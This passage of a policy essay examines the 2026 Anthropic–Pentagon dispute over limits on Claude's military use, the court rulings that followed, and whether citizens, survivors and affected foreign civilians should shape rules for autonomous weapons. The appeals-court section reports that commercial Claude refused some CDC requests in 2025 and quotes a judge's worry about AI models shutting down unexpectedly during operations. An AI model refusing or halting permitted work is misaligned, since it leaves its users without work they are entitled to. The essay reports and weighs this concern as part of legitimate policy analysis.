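Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Palantir had built Claude into Maven and that American forces were using the system to suggest targets in Iran.

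In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these facts as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on one of the lawsuits that followed.

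In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), applied the limit on weapons only to those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". He accepted that even these might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. The limit therefore didn't cover software that proposes targets to an officer, even one who has to clear sixty an hour.

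On the day Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the Pentagon didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement either, according to DW. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides may still have failed to agree partly because they defined "autonomous" differently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards "at will". The main disagreement seems to have been over who could change the limit. The Pentagon can revise its own policy whenever it likes, but it would need Anthropic's consent to remove a limit from a contract.

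Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The supply-chain risk label is meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

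On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

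OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of the ban and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with The Department of War* (2026). The published wording allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends on what those rules require, and the 2023 directive doesn't require a human to approve every attack. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

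### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures in March and struck them down on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it.

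A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of what the company said, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

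The judges also differed over the danger. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the military tests each model first. Her finding addresses the fear of sabotage, but it addresses Katsas's concern less well, because a model may still refuse a request as a result of how the company trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But officials conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the risk of refusals is a reason to test every supplier's models, not to single out one supplier.

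On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Winning would clear Anthropic's name but would not necessarily bring back its Pentagon work. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, and in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

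Polls can't show which side the public supported. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed nine countries around the time of the dispute, but they had set their questions beforehand and did not ask about it. Both sides could cite the American results, because respondents strongly supported human control in principle but also mildly accepted an autonomous defence system. Neither finding shows whether people would want a company or the government to set the limit.

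### What the disputes changed

| | Project Maven | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's conduct | Google left, and pledged until 2025 not to build AI for weapons | Anthropic kept its two limits and was losing its classified work |
| Contract terms | No public sign that Palantir accepted limits | "Any lawful use" stayed the standard; OpenAI's limit depends on Pentagon policy |
| The state's policy | Maven grew; the Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020 | No concession on autonomy; officials penalised the supplier |
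| Public attention | The public learned about a partnership that Google and the Pentagon had kept quiet | Emails and negotiating positions became public |

Each dispute changed one company's conduct, but neither visibly tightened the rules on what a weapon may do. The Pentagon's January strategy already contained the "any lawful use" rule, so Anthropic's refusal did not cause it.

A refusal can constrain an army only if the other suppliers also refuse or have nothing as good to sell. The Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, but switching still took time. On 5 March it gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude, and on 11 September it was still moving classified work. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay. A supplier that can cause six or seven months of disruption has some bargaining power, but the Pentagon was evidently willing to accept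 that much disruption.

### What engineers know that citizens don't

Engineers know how the software fails. In the emails that Lin quotes, Amodei based his proposals on the "edge cases, and failure modes" of Anthropic's own models and said he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A citizens' panel would have to learn about those failures from someone like him, and might not know which questions to ask.

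AI companies and their staff may not know how the military uses their systems. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and Google's managers resisted employees who wanted to know more about Maven. An engineer may therefore know that a model misreads one image in fifty but not whether an officer will check the image before anyone fires. Technical knowledge also can't settle how many errors are acceptable.

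Staff protests also have more leverage than public panels. A ministry can ignore a panel's report with few consequences, but Google needed skilled staff and a good public image, and its employees could damage both. Mahr notes that traditional defence contractors face no comparable pressure, so protests may lose influence as more of the work moves to companies like Palantir.

Disputes can also reveal what governments and companies would rather not disclose. Without the Maven controversy, few people would have heard of the programme in 2018. Anthropic's lawsuit put months of private emails into a public court record. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue separately for the contracts, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies' agreements include a provision for sharing information with the Pentagon in both directions. A citizens' panel could use material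 like this but would not have had the power to obtain it.

### Should suppliers have a say at all?

The government opposes supplier limits on democratic grounds. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, a commander might have had to call the company during an attack. Amodei denies that Anthropic ever wanted a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence that it sought to restrict those decisions beyond its usage policy.

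The worry is reasonable even if Michael misread the offer. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Some people will think he was right, but Ukrainians could not vote him out. People who are pleased that Anthropic could limit the Pentagon might not trust every other supplier with the same power.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another one. The remaining dispute is whether a supplier may stay and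 keep its conditions. If the Pentagon freely accepts those conditions, they do not seem undemocratic, since officials can always buy elsewhere.

The democratic argument also gives little support to leaving the whole question to Hegseth. Congress has passed no law on how much autonomy a weapon may have, so "any lawful use" defers less to elected lawmakers than it seems to. The limits come mainly from a directive that Pentagon officials can replace. If the American people should decide, that is a reason for a statute, or for a public process to advise on one.

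Employees are no more representative of the public than executives. Google's parent company had about 85,000 staff in early 2018, and fewer than 4% of them, a self-selected group, signed the Maven letter. No one asked the soldiers who might have relied on the software or the people living where the drones flew.

Companies also have money at stake, which can push them either way. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so its stand is hard to dismiss as marketing. Yet a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, and government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Google's record is a better reason for doubt. It adopted its pledge when its staff were in revolt and dropped it when the market for defence work looked more attractive. Whatever its executives believed, no one outside the company had any say in either decision.

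### Can a dispute lead to deliberation?

Later in 2018, after the Google protest over Maven, the Defense Innovation Board began work on ethical principles for AI, which it took to public sessions the following year. The timing suggests that the protest helped persuade the Pentagon that it needed such principles, although officials had other reasons, including the wish to recruit engineers. The board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google and at the time still a director of its parent company. The sessions were hearings at which anyone could speak, so they did not involve deliberation among a cross-section of the public.

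The Anthropic dispute has so far led to lawsuits and some activity in Congress. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but it is unclear how much the dispute influenced them. In the Washington appeal, outsiders filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, according to the list of lawyers in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's supporters included retired officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This was a broad consultation in a sense, but the participants selected themselves, and the judges had to decide whether Hegseth had acted lawfully, not what a weapon should be allowed to do. In the San Francisco case, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology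 best. If they are right, the dispute has made further protests less likely.

Citizens' forums usually lack a precise question and an audience, and a dispute can supply both. In February 2026 a panel could have considered whether the Pentagon should be free to use a language model in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and if not, whether a contract, a directive or a statute should set the limit. The ultimatum left no time for this. Amodei and Michael had been trading emails for only twelve weeks when it expired, and the British forum sketched earlier would take about 29. But the Pentagon then allowed itself almost 26 weeks to stop using Claude. Congress could require existing terms to stay in place for a fixed period when a supplier and the Pentagon break off talks over a limit on the use of force. During that period, a citizens' forum would consider the disputed clause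 and a committee of Congress would answer its report.

The Pentagon would object that this lets any supplier delay a weapon by starting a dispute. Congress could reduce that risk by restricting the measure to limits on lethal force and allowing a waiver in wartime. But American forces were already fighting in Iran when the courts took up Anthropic's case, so officials would probably have used the waiver at once.

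## Should the people who live with the consequences help decide?

A forum of British residents could match the country's population on age, income and views about drones, yet include nobody whose house a drone might hit. Inviting people who live where the drones fly seems fair, but it is harder to say who those people are and whether they should get a vote, a hearing, or only compensation when something goes wrong.

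### Who bears the consequences

Civilians who live where the weapons strike have the most obvious claim to a say, but they can rarely vote in the state that makes the decisions. A paper co-written by the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale recounts an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children. People rather than software had chosen the target, but the victims had no more say over those people than they would have had over a machine. Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, and Ukrainians have no vote on the weapons Russia flies at them. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that autonomous machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. African civilians still suffer the consequences of cluster munitions that other countries made, according to allAfrica's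 *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The main exception is a state that fights on its own territory, because the people who live with its weapons may also be its voters. Ukrainians live under both Russian and Ukrainian drones, and in peacetime they can vote out the government that controls the Ukrainian ones.

| Group | How the weapons affect them | Can they vote in the deciding state? |
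|---|---|---|
| Civilians where the weapons strike | Death, injury, lost homes, places they dare not go | Rarely, unless the state fights at home |
| The state's own soldiers | Less exposure to enemy fire; danger if the weapon misidentifies them | Usually |
| Enemy soldiers | Death or injury; perhaps no way to surrender | No |
| People near test ranges and bases | Crashes, closed land, the risk of an enemy attack on the base | At home yes, around foreign bases no |
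| People whose data help to pick targets | Surveillance, mistaken identification | Rarely |

The state's own soldiers may gain the most. The Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* quotes Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, as saying that AI reduces the risks to soldiers facing a larger enemy and is "about our survival". CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit that used five to ten drones for each hit would need only one or two. But CSIS also says that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", so families living inside that radius might weigh the benefits and risks differently.

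Enemy soldiers also have a claim to help decide, though a less popular one, because whoever writes the rules for autonomous drones decides whether soldiers can still surrender to them. In the reported test near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering. In 2023, another Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera, and its pilots understood and led him to their lines.

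The people in the table's last row are harmed before any weapon is launched. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza apparently rely on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents, and that the military uses their personal data to predict threats and identify targets. One reported tool, Lavender, marks suspected militants. The military reportedly decided that killing 15 or 20 other people was acceptable for each junior Hamas member it targeted, according to Fortune (2024). The military replied that it does not strike when it expects civilian harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage. Lavender only proposes targets, so a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover these people.

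### Who is owed a vote?

Philosophers call the question of who belongs in an electorate the boundary problem. A country can't solve it by voting, because it would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. One proposed answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available but immediately listed its awkward results. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in American elections.

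Countries usually define their electorates by nationality. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that this makes sense only because people with a shared territory and history tend to affect one another's interests. If those shared interests are what count, the electorate should include everyone who has them, whatever their nationality. A fishing quota, for example, binds only the fishermen of the country that sets it, but it affects everyone who fishes the same sea.

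Goodin then found a problem with the word "affected". Suppose a government is choosing which of two valleys to send drones to. If only the people actually affected may vote, the voters are the residents of the chosen valley, and nobody knows who they are until the choice is made. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any of the options would affect, so residents of both valleys would vote. But somebody also has to choose the options, and the government could have considered other valleys too. Goodin concluded that, ideally, virtually everyone in the world should vote on virtually everything. Since that is impossible, he suggested international law as a substitute, which would compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no part in.

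Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one. But the principle was meant to draw boundaries, and Lagerspetz thinks this reading makes it useless for that purpose because it implies there shouldn't be any. Lagerspetz also notes that if being affected earns people a vote, those who are unaffected should not have one, because a million of them could outvote the thousand who are affected. This is uncomfortable for a country that fights abroad, because most of its voters will never see the drones they are voting on.

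On a narrower view, everyone subject to a state's laws should have a vote. The French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges relied on this view when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that this view would still extend the electorate beyond a country's borders. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their money or planning terrorism. If those foreigners are subject to the law, they should have a vote, or at least a vote on that law.

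The case for leaving the decision to citizens rests on self-determination. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Groups can have a similar right to decide for themselves. The Navajo Nation may choose the language of its schools even though the choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere. Stilz accepts that a state must take outsiders' interests into account and must not seriously harm them, but she denies that this gives them a share in the decision.

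Nozick's example of the rejected suitor gives weaker support for letting only citizens vote when the vote is about weapons, because the suitor had no right to what he lost, while a bystander has a right not to be killed. Stilz limits self-determination by what justice requires, so her view doesn't permit a state to ignore the bystander, but it does mean that the bystander has to be protected by some means other than a vote.

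### A patrol over a foreign district

Suppose a democracy of 60 million people plans to fly autonomous drones over a district abroad where 200,000 people live. On Stilz's view, the 60 million decide, within the limits of the law of war and ordinary morality.

If only those subject to a state's laws may vote, whether the residents get a vote depends on the drones' instructions. If the drones attack only missile launchers, the residents are in danger, but nobody is giving them orders. If the drones attack anyone who crosses a certain road after dark, the residents live under a curfew that a foreign state enforces by killing people. They then seem subject to that state's authority, even though no statute mentions them.

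Under the all-affected principle the residents get a vote in either case, but they would have little influence because they would make up only about 0.3% of the enlarged electorate. Fung and Gray consider influence in proportion to the stakes a more natural reading of the principle than equal votes, though harder to put into practice. For the residents to have half the total weight, each of their votes would have to count 300 times as much as a citizen's. But a united district could then ground the drones with the support of a handful of citizens.

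Stilz makes the same point about numbers with an example of air pollution. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together on factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia, the Peruvians could outvote their neighbours. The Bolivians might do better with an international commission that had to hear them and let them appeal. The residents of the district are much more heavily outnumbered than the Bolivians, so her argument applies even more strongly to them.

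### Could an enemy population veto self-defence?

Giving everyone affected a vote would be worse still in a war of self-defence. Russia has roughly four times as many people as Ukraine, so a joint vote on Ukraine's drones would let Russians disarm the country their government had invaded. Denying aggressors a vote would require someone to rule on who the aggressor is, and nearly every government at war says it is defending itself.

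This seems to me a decisive objection to giving enemy populations a vote, but not to hearing from them. Armies already accept limits that protect the enemy, such as the bans on poison gas and on killing prisoners, and these didn't require the enemy's vote. A panel could hear a former prisoner of war describe how he tried to surrender to a drone without giving him any power over whether the drone flies.

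Not knowing in advance whom a weapon will affect is also a smaller problem once voting is ruled out. Nobody can list the people a drone will hit next year, but a ministry knows where it has flown drones, where it has bases and whose data it collects. A forum could hear from people in those places as examples of those who might be affected. Compensation comes after the event, when the victims can be identified. Goodin's two meanings of "affected" therefore suit different remedies, a hearing for people who might be harmed and compensation for those who were.

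Stilz would point out that a hearing isn't democratic, since a kind monarch can listen to his subjects and then do as he likes. She is right, so the hearing should come with conditions. The ministry's written reply to the forum should address what the witnesses said, and the witnesses should have a body to complain to if the ministry ignores them.

Some protections for outsiders don't require them to attend. Fung and Gray mention rules that require decision-makers to review how a choice will affect outsiders. One that would suit weapons is Wolfendale's proposal to build a principle of the moral equality of non-combatants into military judgments of "acceptable risk". A forum could apply it by asking members to set the drone's maximum error rate twice, once for a foreign town and once for their own, and to justify any difference.

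A state should still consult its citizens. Walzer argues in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* that American presidents relaxed the rules on drone strikes on their own, without public debate. Neither Afghans nor the American public had a say, but only Americans could vote against those responsible.

### Redress after a strike

Victims get poor redress even where people make all the decisions. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists investigated it. It then admitted the mistake, promised payments to the family and disciplined nobody. American law lets foreigners claim compensation for damage that US forces cause abroad, but not for damage caused in combat, so families depend on voluntary payments. Congress had authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

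Foreign courts have offered a little more. After an American drone strike killed members of a Yemeni family in 2012, their relatives sued Germany, because the US air base at Ramstein relays signals to the drones. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the state can owe protection to foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to German authority and a serious danger that another state is systematically breaking international law. The court found no such danger and dismissed the complaint. By then the relatives had forced a government they could not vote for to defend itself in public for more than ten years.

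Autonomous weapons would make claims like this harder to bring, because survivors may not know how they came to be hit, whereas a man who steps on a landmine knows what injured him. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), Ali, an IT technician in Gaza, recalls working on a rooftop when he heard a drone unusually close and saw a red light come down no more than 20 metres in front of him. The blast threw him off his chair. Nobody on the roof could tell whether an analyst or a program had selected the target, or whether the strike was a mistake. A right to redress for autonomous strikes would first require a duty to record how the weapon selected its target and to tell the survivors.

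### What survivors changed in treaties

Survivors of other weapons have taken part in treaty negotiations for thirty years, and their influence is visible in the text of some treaties.

The campaign against landmines brought amputees from Cambodia and elsewhere to the talks that produced the 1997 ban. Early drafts put no real duty on states to help people whom mines had already injured. The Landmine Survivors Network, founded by two Americans who had lost legs to mines, lobbied for one and worked on the wording. The final treaty requires states "in a position to do so" to provide care, rehabilitation and help with returning to work and society. Others also asked for this duty, and the qualifying phrase lets any government claim it lacks the money. Still, its addition after the early drafts is better evidence of influence than most citizens' assemblies can produce.

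Survivors got more from the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The aid organisation Handicap International had recruited a group of them, called the Ban Advocates, to speak at conferences and lobby delegates. One of the best known, Branislav Kapetanović, was a Serbian bomb-disposal worker who had lost both arms and both legs. The convention has its own article on helping victims, which does not limit the duty to governments "in a position to do so". It defines victims to include affected families and communities, and requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" them when planning assistance. This gives affected people a continuing role in carrying out the treaty, which none of the citizens' panels on AI has had.

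A survivor also helped persuade Afghanistan to sign the convention. The country had not planned to sign at the ceremony in Oslo that December, but Soraj Ghulam Habib, an Afghan teenager who had lost his legs to a cluster bomblet, pressed its delegation, which obtained permission from Kabul and signed. Serbia, by contrast, has never joined, although it hosted a conference of affected countries in 2007.

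Survivors and campaigners lost where important military interests were at stake. Campaigners fought a clause that lets member states carry out joint operations with allies who still use cluster munitions, but the clause stayed in. The convention also makes the country where victims live responsible for helping them, while the states that dropped the bombs are only "strongly encouraged" to help clear them.

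The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons follows the same pattern. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki addressed the negotiators, as did people from places where nuclear powers had tested their bombs. The United States carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands while it administered them, and the islanders had no vote in Washington. Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father blamed British tests for his blindness, presented a joint statement from indigenous groups. The first draft of the treaty mentioned victims of nuclear use and testing but apparently not indigenous peoples. The final preamble recognises "the disproportionate impact of nuclear-weapon activities on indigenous peoples", and the treaty requires members to help victims in their territory and clean up contaminated land. Members that have used or tested nuclear weapons must also assist the affected countries, but no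 state that has tested them has joined.

Across these treaties, survivors' influence is clearest in the provisions on care for victims. Their influence on the bans themselves is harder to isolate because they campaigned alongside the Red Cross, large charities and sympathetic governments. They probably made it more embarrassing to argue for exceptions, but that effect can't be seen in the treaty drafts.

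### Regional meetings on autonomous weapons

Because few survivors of autonomous weapons can be identified so far, governments have mostly spoken for the people likely to be affected. Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean states in Belén in February 2023, and more than 30 of them endorsed a statement calling for a binding treaty. Caribbean governments adopted their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. The Philippines held a meeting for the Indo-Pacific that December, and West African states met in Freetown in April 2024.

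These meetings helped bring in countries that send small delegations to Geneva or none. They also raised concerns that matter less to the large military powers, such as the danger of criminal gangs and other armed groups getting the weapons. But the participants were mainly officials, joined by the Red Cross and campaigners, and I know of no sentence in the resulting statements that anyone has traced to a person harmed by such a weapon. The meetings represent people indirectly, and only as well as their governments do, so citizens can't count on being represented if their own army wants the drones.

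allAfrica's article, by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, urges African states to use their experience of cluster munitions to demand stronger safeguards. Following the precedent would also mean bringing the people who had that experience.

### Who picks the witnesses?

Handicap International chose the Ban Advocates, naturally picking survivors who wanted a ban. A defence ministry could fairly object that it was hearing from the campaign twice. Research on American drone strikes in Pakistan suggests the objection has some merit.

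In 2012 law clinics at Stanford and New York University published *Living Under Drones*, which drew on more than 130 interviews. Witnesses and relatives of the dead described constant fear and said that some parents kept their children home from school. A legal charity that represented victims had helped find many of the interviewees. A few years later the political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed about 150 people from North Waziristan, the district that American drones had struck most often. Roughly four in five endorsed the strikes, often because they feared the militants and the Pakistani army's bombardments more than the drones.

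Shah didn't choose his interviewees at random either, so his figure is no more reliable as an estimate of what the district thought. The two studies are compatible, since a mother and her neighbour can both be telling the truth when she describes her terror and the neighbour prefers drones to artillery. Testimony is good evidence of how a weapon affects people, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them want it banned.

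A forum could reduce bias in its selection of witnesses by publishing how it found each one and by recruiting some through clinics or displacement registers instead of campaign groups. It should also seek out people who live under the weapons and support their use. Ministries choose their witnesses too, and a serving officer is at least as unlikely to criticise his ministry as a survivor is to criticise the campaign group that brought him.

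### What people in Ukraine and Gaza have said

No one appears to have published a survey of people in Ukraine or Gaza on what rules autonomous weapons should follow. The closest evidence from Ukraine gives little reason to expect that people under attack will vote for restraint.

In July 2022 Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon asked more than 1,000 Ukrainians to choose between strategies with different consequences. Respondents strongly preferred those that kept Ukraine politically independent, even when concessions would have meant fewer deaths or a lower risk of a nuclear strike. Attitudes to the enemy have hardened since. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainians believe Ukraine should hit facilities in Russia* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,003 people by KIIS, a Kyiv institute, in January 2026. In that survey, 80% wanted Ukraine to strike more than military targets in Russia, up from 52% in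 February 2023, and a quarter said Ukraine should strike the Russian population, up from 13%.

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime regardless of public opinion. The figure is a good reason to give affected people a say only within limits, as Stilz does. It is also a reminder that Ukrainians are affected both by Russia's weapons and by the harm their own weapons might prevent, so any organiser who invites them only as victims will misunderstand some of their answers.

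Ukrainian soldiers have been more cautious about autonomy than the civilian mood might suggest. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says every branch of the forces they had spoken to wanted a human in the loop because the software still made too many mistakes. If mistakes become rare, soldiers will have good reason to prefer autonomous weapons, which keep them further from the front.

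Civilians near the front have more immediate worries. According to the Conflict Intelligence Team, which tracks attacks in the war, drones of all kinds injured more than three times as many people in 2025 as in 2024 and killed 2.85 times as many. The group concludes that harm to civilians depends first on the choices of those who use a weapon and only then on its technical features. Nonviolent Peaceforce's *Civilian Harm Escalates as Ukraine Marks Four Years of Full-Scale Invasion* draws on interviews with 261 evacuees and surveys of local partners. It is accompanied by an appeal for protected vehicles, working radios and spare parts for the volunteers who drive people out under fire. Such volunteers could answer a forum's questions about meaningful human control, but that may not be the subject they most want to be asked about.

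The evidence from Gaza is mostly testimony about living under surveillance. In Qantara's *A new era of automated violence*, people displaced by the war say they depended on their phones to find relatives, shelter and news of danger, while the same phones exposed them to tracking and attack. That dilemma would be hard to measure in a poll, and anyone who tried to run one would face it too.

### Local publics during a war

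Mahr discusses a proposal by Pesch and colleagues to create "local publics". Organisers would bring together varied people from the communities a technology will affect and let them judge it. Pesch and colleagues had technologies with local impacts in mind, and the idea transfers well to a drone test range. The residents are known, are mostly citizens, and can meet safely to discuss flight paths, crashes and what the army should tell them.

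It is much harder to transfer to a town near the front, though not impossible. La Terriere (2026), who directs the Ukrainian work of the civilian-protection organisation CIVIC, describes communities that help plan their own protection. Some have volunteer fire brigades, led by women, that have cut response times. La Terriere adds that contact between civilians and the military helps these arrangements last as weapons change. Such a group could influence where a drone may search for targets by telling Ukrainian commanders where people shelter and which roads evacuees use. But it has no such channel to the Russian commanders whose drones it fears more.

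People in a wartime community also have different views. The Public Interest Journalism Lab studied how Ukrainians regard martial law restrictions and found that priorities differed between social groups, with soldiers and veterans emphasising freedom of movement and control over their own lives. A local public drawn from those who remained in a front-line town would include many older people and few men of fighting age who were free to attend.

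Limits on free speech are a bigger obstacle. Ukraine postponed its national elections under martial law, and someone who criticises the army's drones in front of neighbours may worry about seeming disloyal. In Russia, a 2022 law punishes "discrediting" the armed forces. Researchers can still ask some questions there. *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025) reports an experiment with a Russian sample on whom people hold responsible for what military drones do. But it is safer to assign responsibility in an invented scenario than to say whether one's own army should have the weapon. In Gaza, an online forum would record who spoke, from where, and what they said about the army, and people there have reason to fear such a record.

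The safest way to hear from these places during a war is probably to invite people who have left. European countries host millions of Ukrainian refugees. Organisers could select some of them to meet in person, without phones or published names, and send two or three to question the experts at a national forum. Refugees differ from those who stayed, and often have relatives whom a careless quotation could endanger. Far fewer people have been able to leave Gaza, so the same method would reveal less about the place where military use of personal data is most extensive. A rule made during a war should therefore be reviewed soon after the war ends, when the people who stayed can speak without worrying about being monitored.

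## Would norms backed by citizens hold if rivals ignore them?

Reviewing a rule after a war only helps if the rule survives the war, and many people who work in defence doubt that it would. They expect a democracy that consults its citizens to restrict itself while its rivals do as they like, and they expect those citizens to drop the rule once an enemy frightens them. The country would then have given up years of weapons development for a norm that did not hold.

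In *Reining in Autonomous Weapons*, Idarand (2023) argues that public disapproval has already affected defence innovation in democracies and could give less responsible adversaries an advantage. He writes from Estonia, which borders Russia and has many companies working on military robots and drones. One of his examples is the European Defence Fund, an EU budget for weapons development, which cannot pay for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the rule covers only strikes on people and only EU money, so Estonia could still pay for such a weapon itself.

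The polls he cites support the objection better. In the Ipsos surveys for Stop Killer Robots, about 52% of respondents in both Russia and China opposed autonomous weapons. If those answers were honest, many people in rival states dislike these weapons too, but their governments can ignore that opposition, so public opinion would restrain only countries whose governments respond to it.

### What happened to the landmine and cluster munition treaties

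The best test comes from two treaties that public campaigns helped to create. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When CCW members agreed only on partial limits in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, and 107 states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. Survivors took part in both campaigns, but nobody convened a citizens' panel. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty.

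Some countries outside the treaties banning antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions changed their behaviour anyway. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and by 2024 the campaign's monitors counted only 12. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 and partly blamed the political climate. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, though partly for military reasons, since mines also hinder a fast-moving army. American restraint weakened when Ukraine needed weapons. Washington sent it cluster munitions in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines in 2024, and in December 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth rescinded the remaining limits on American mines. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine.

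Then members began to leave these treaties. Lithuania's parliament voted by 103 to 1 in July 2024 to quit the cluster munitions treaty, and in March 2025 it became the first country to leave. That month the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave the landmine treaty.

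| Country | Vote in parliament to leave the landmine treaty, 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14, April | 27 December 2025 |
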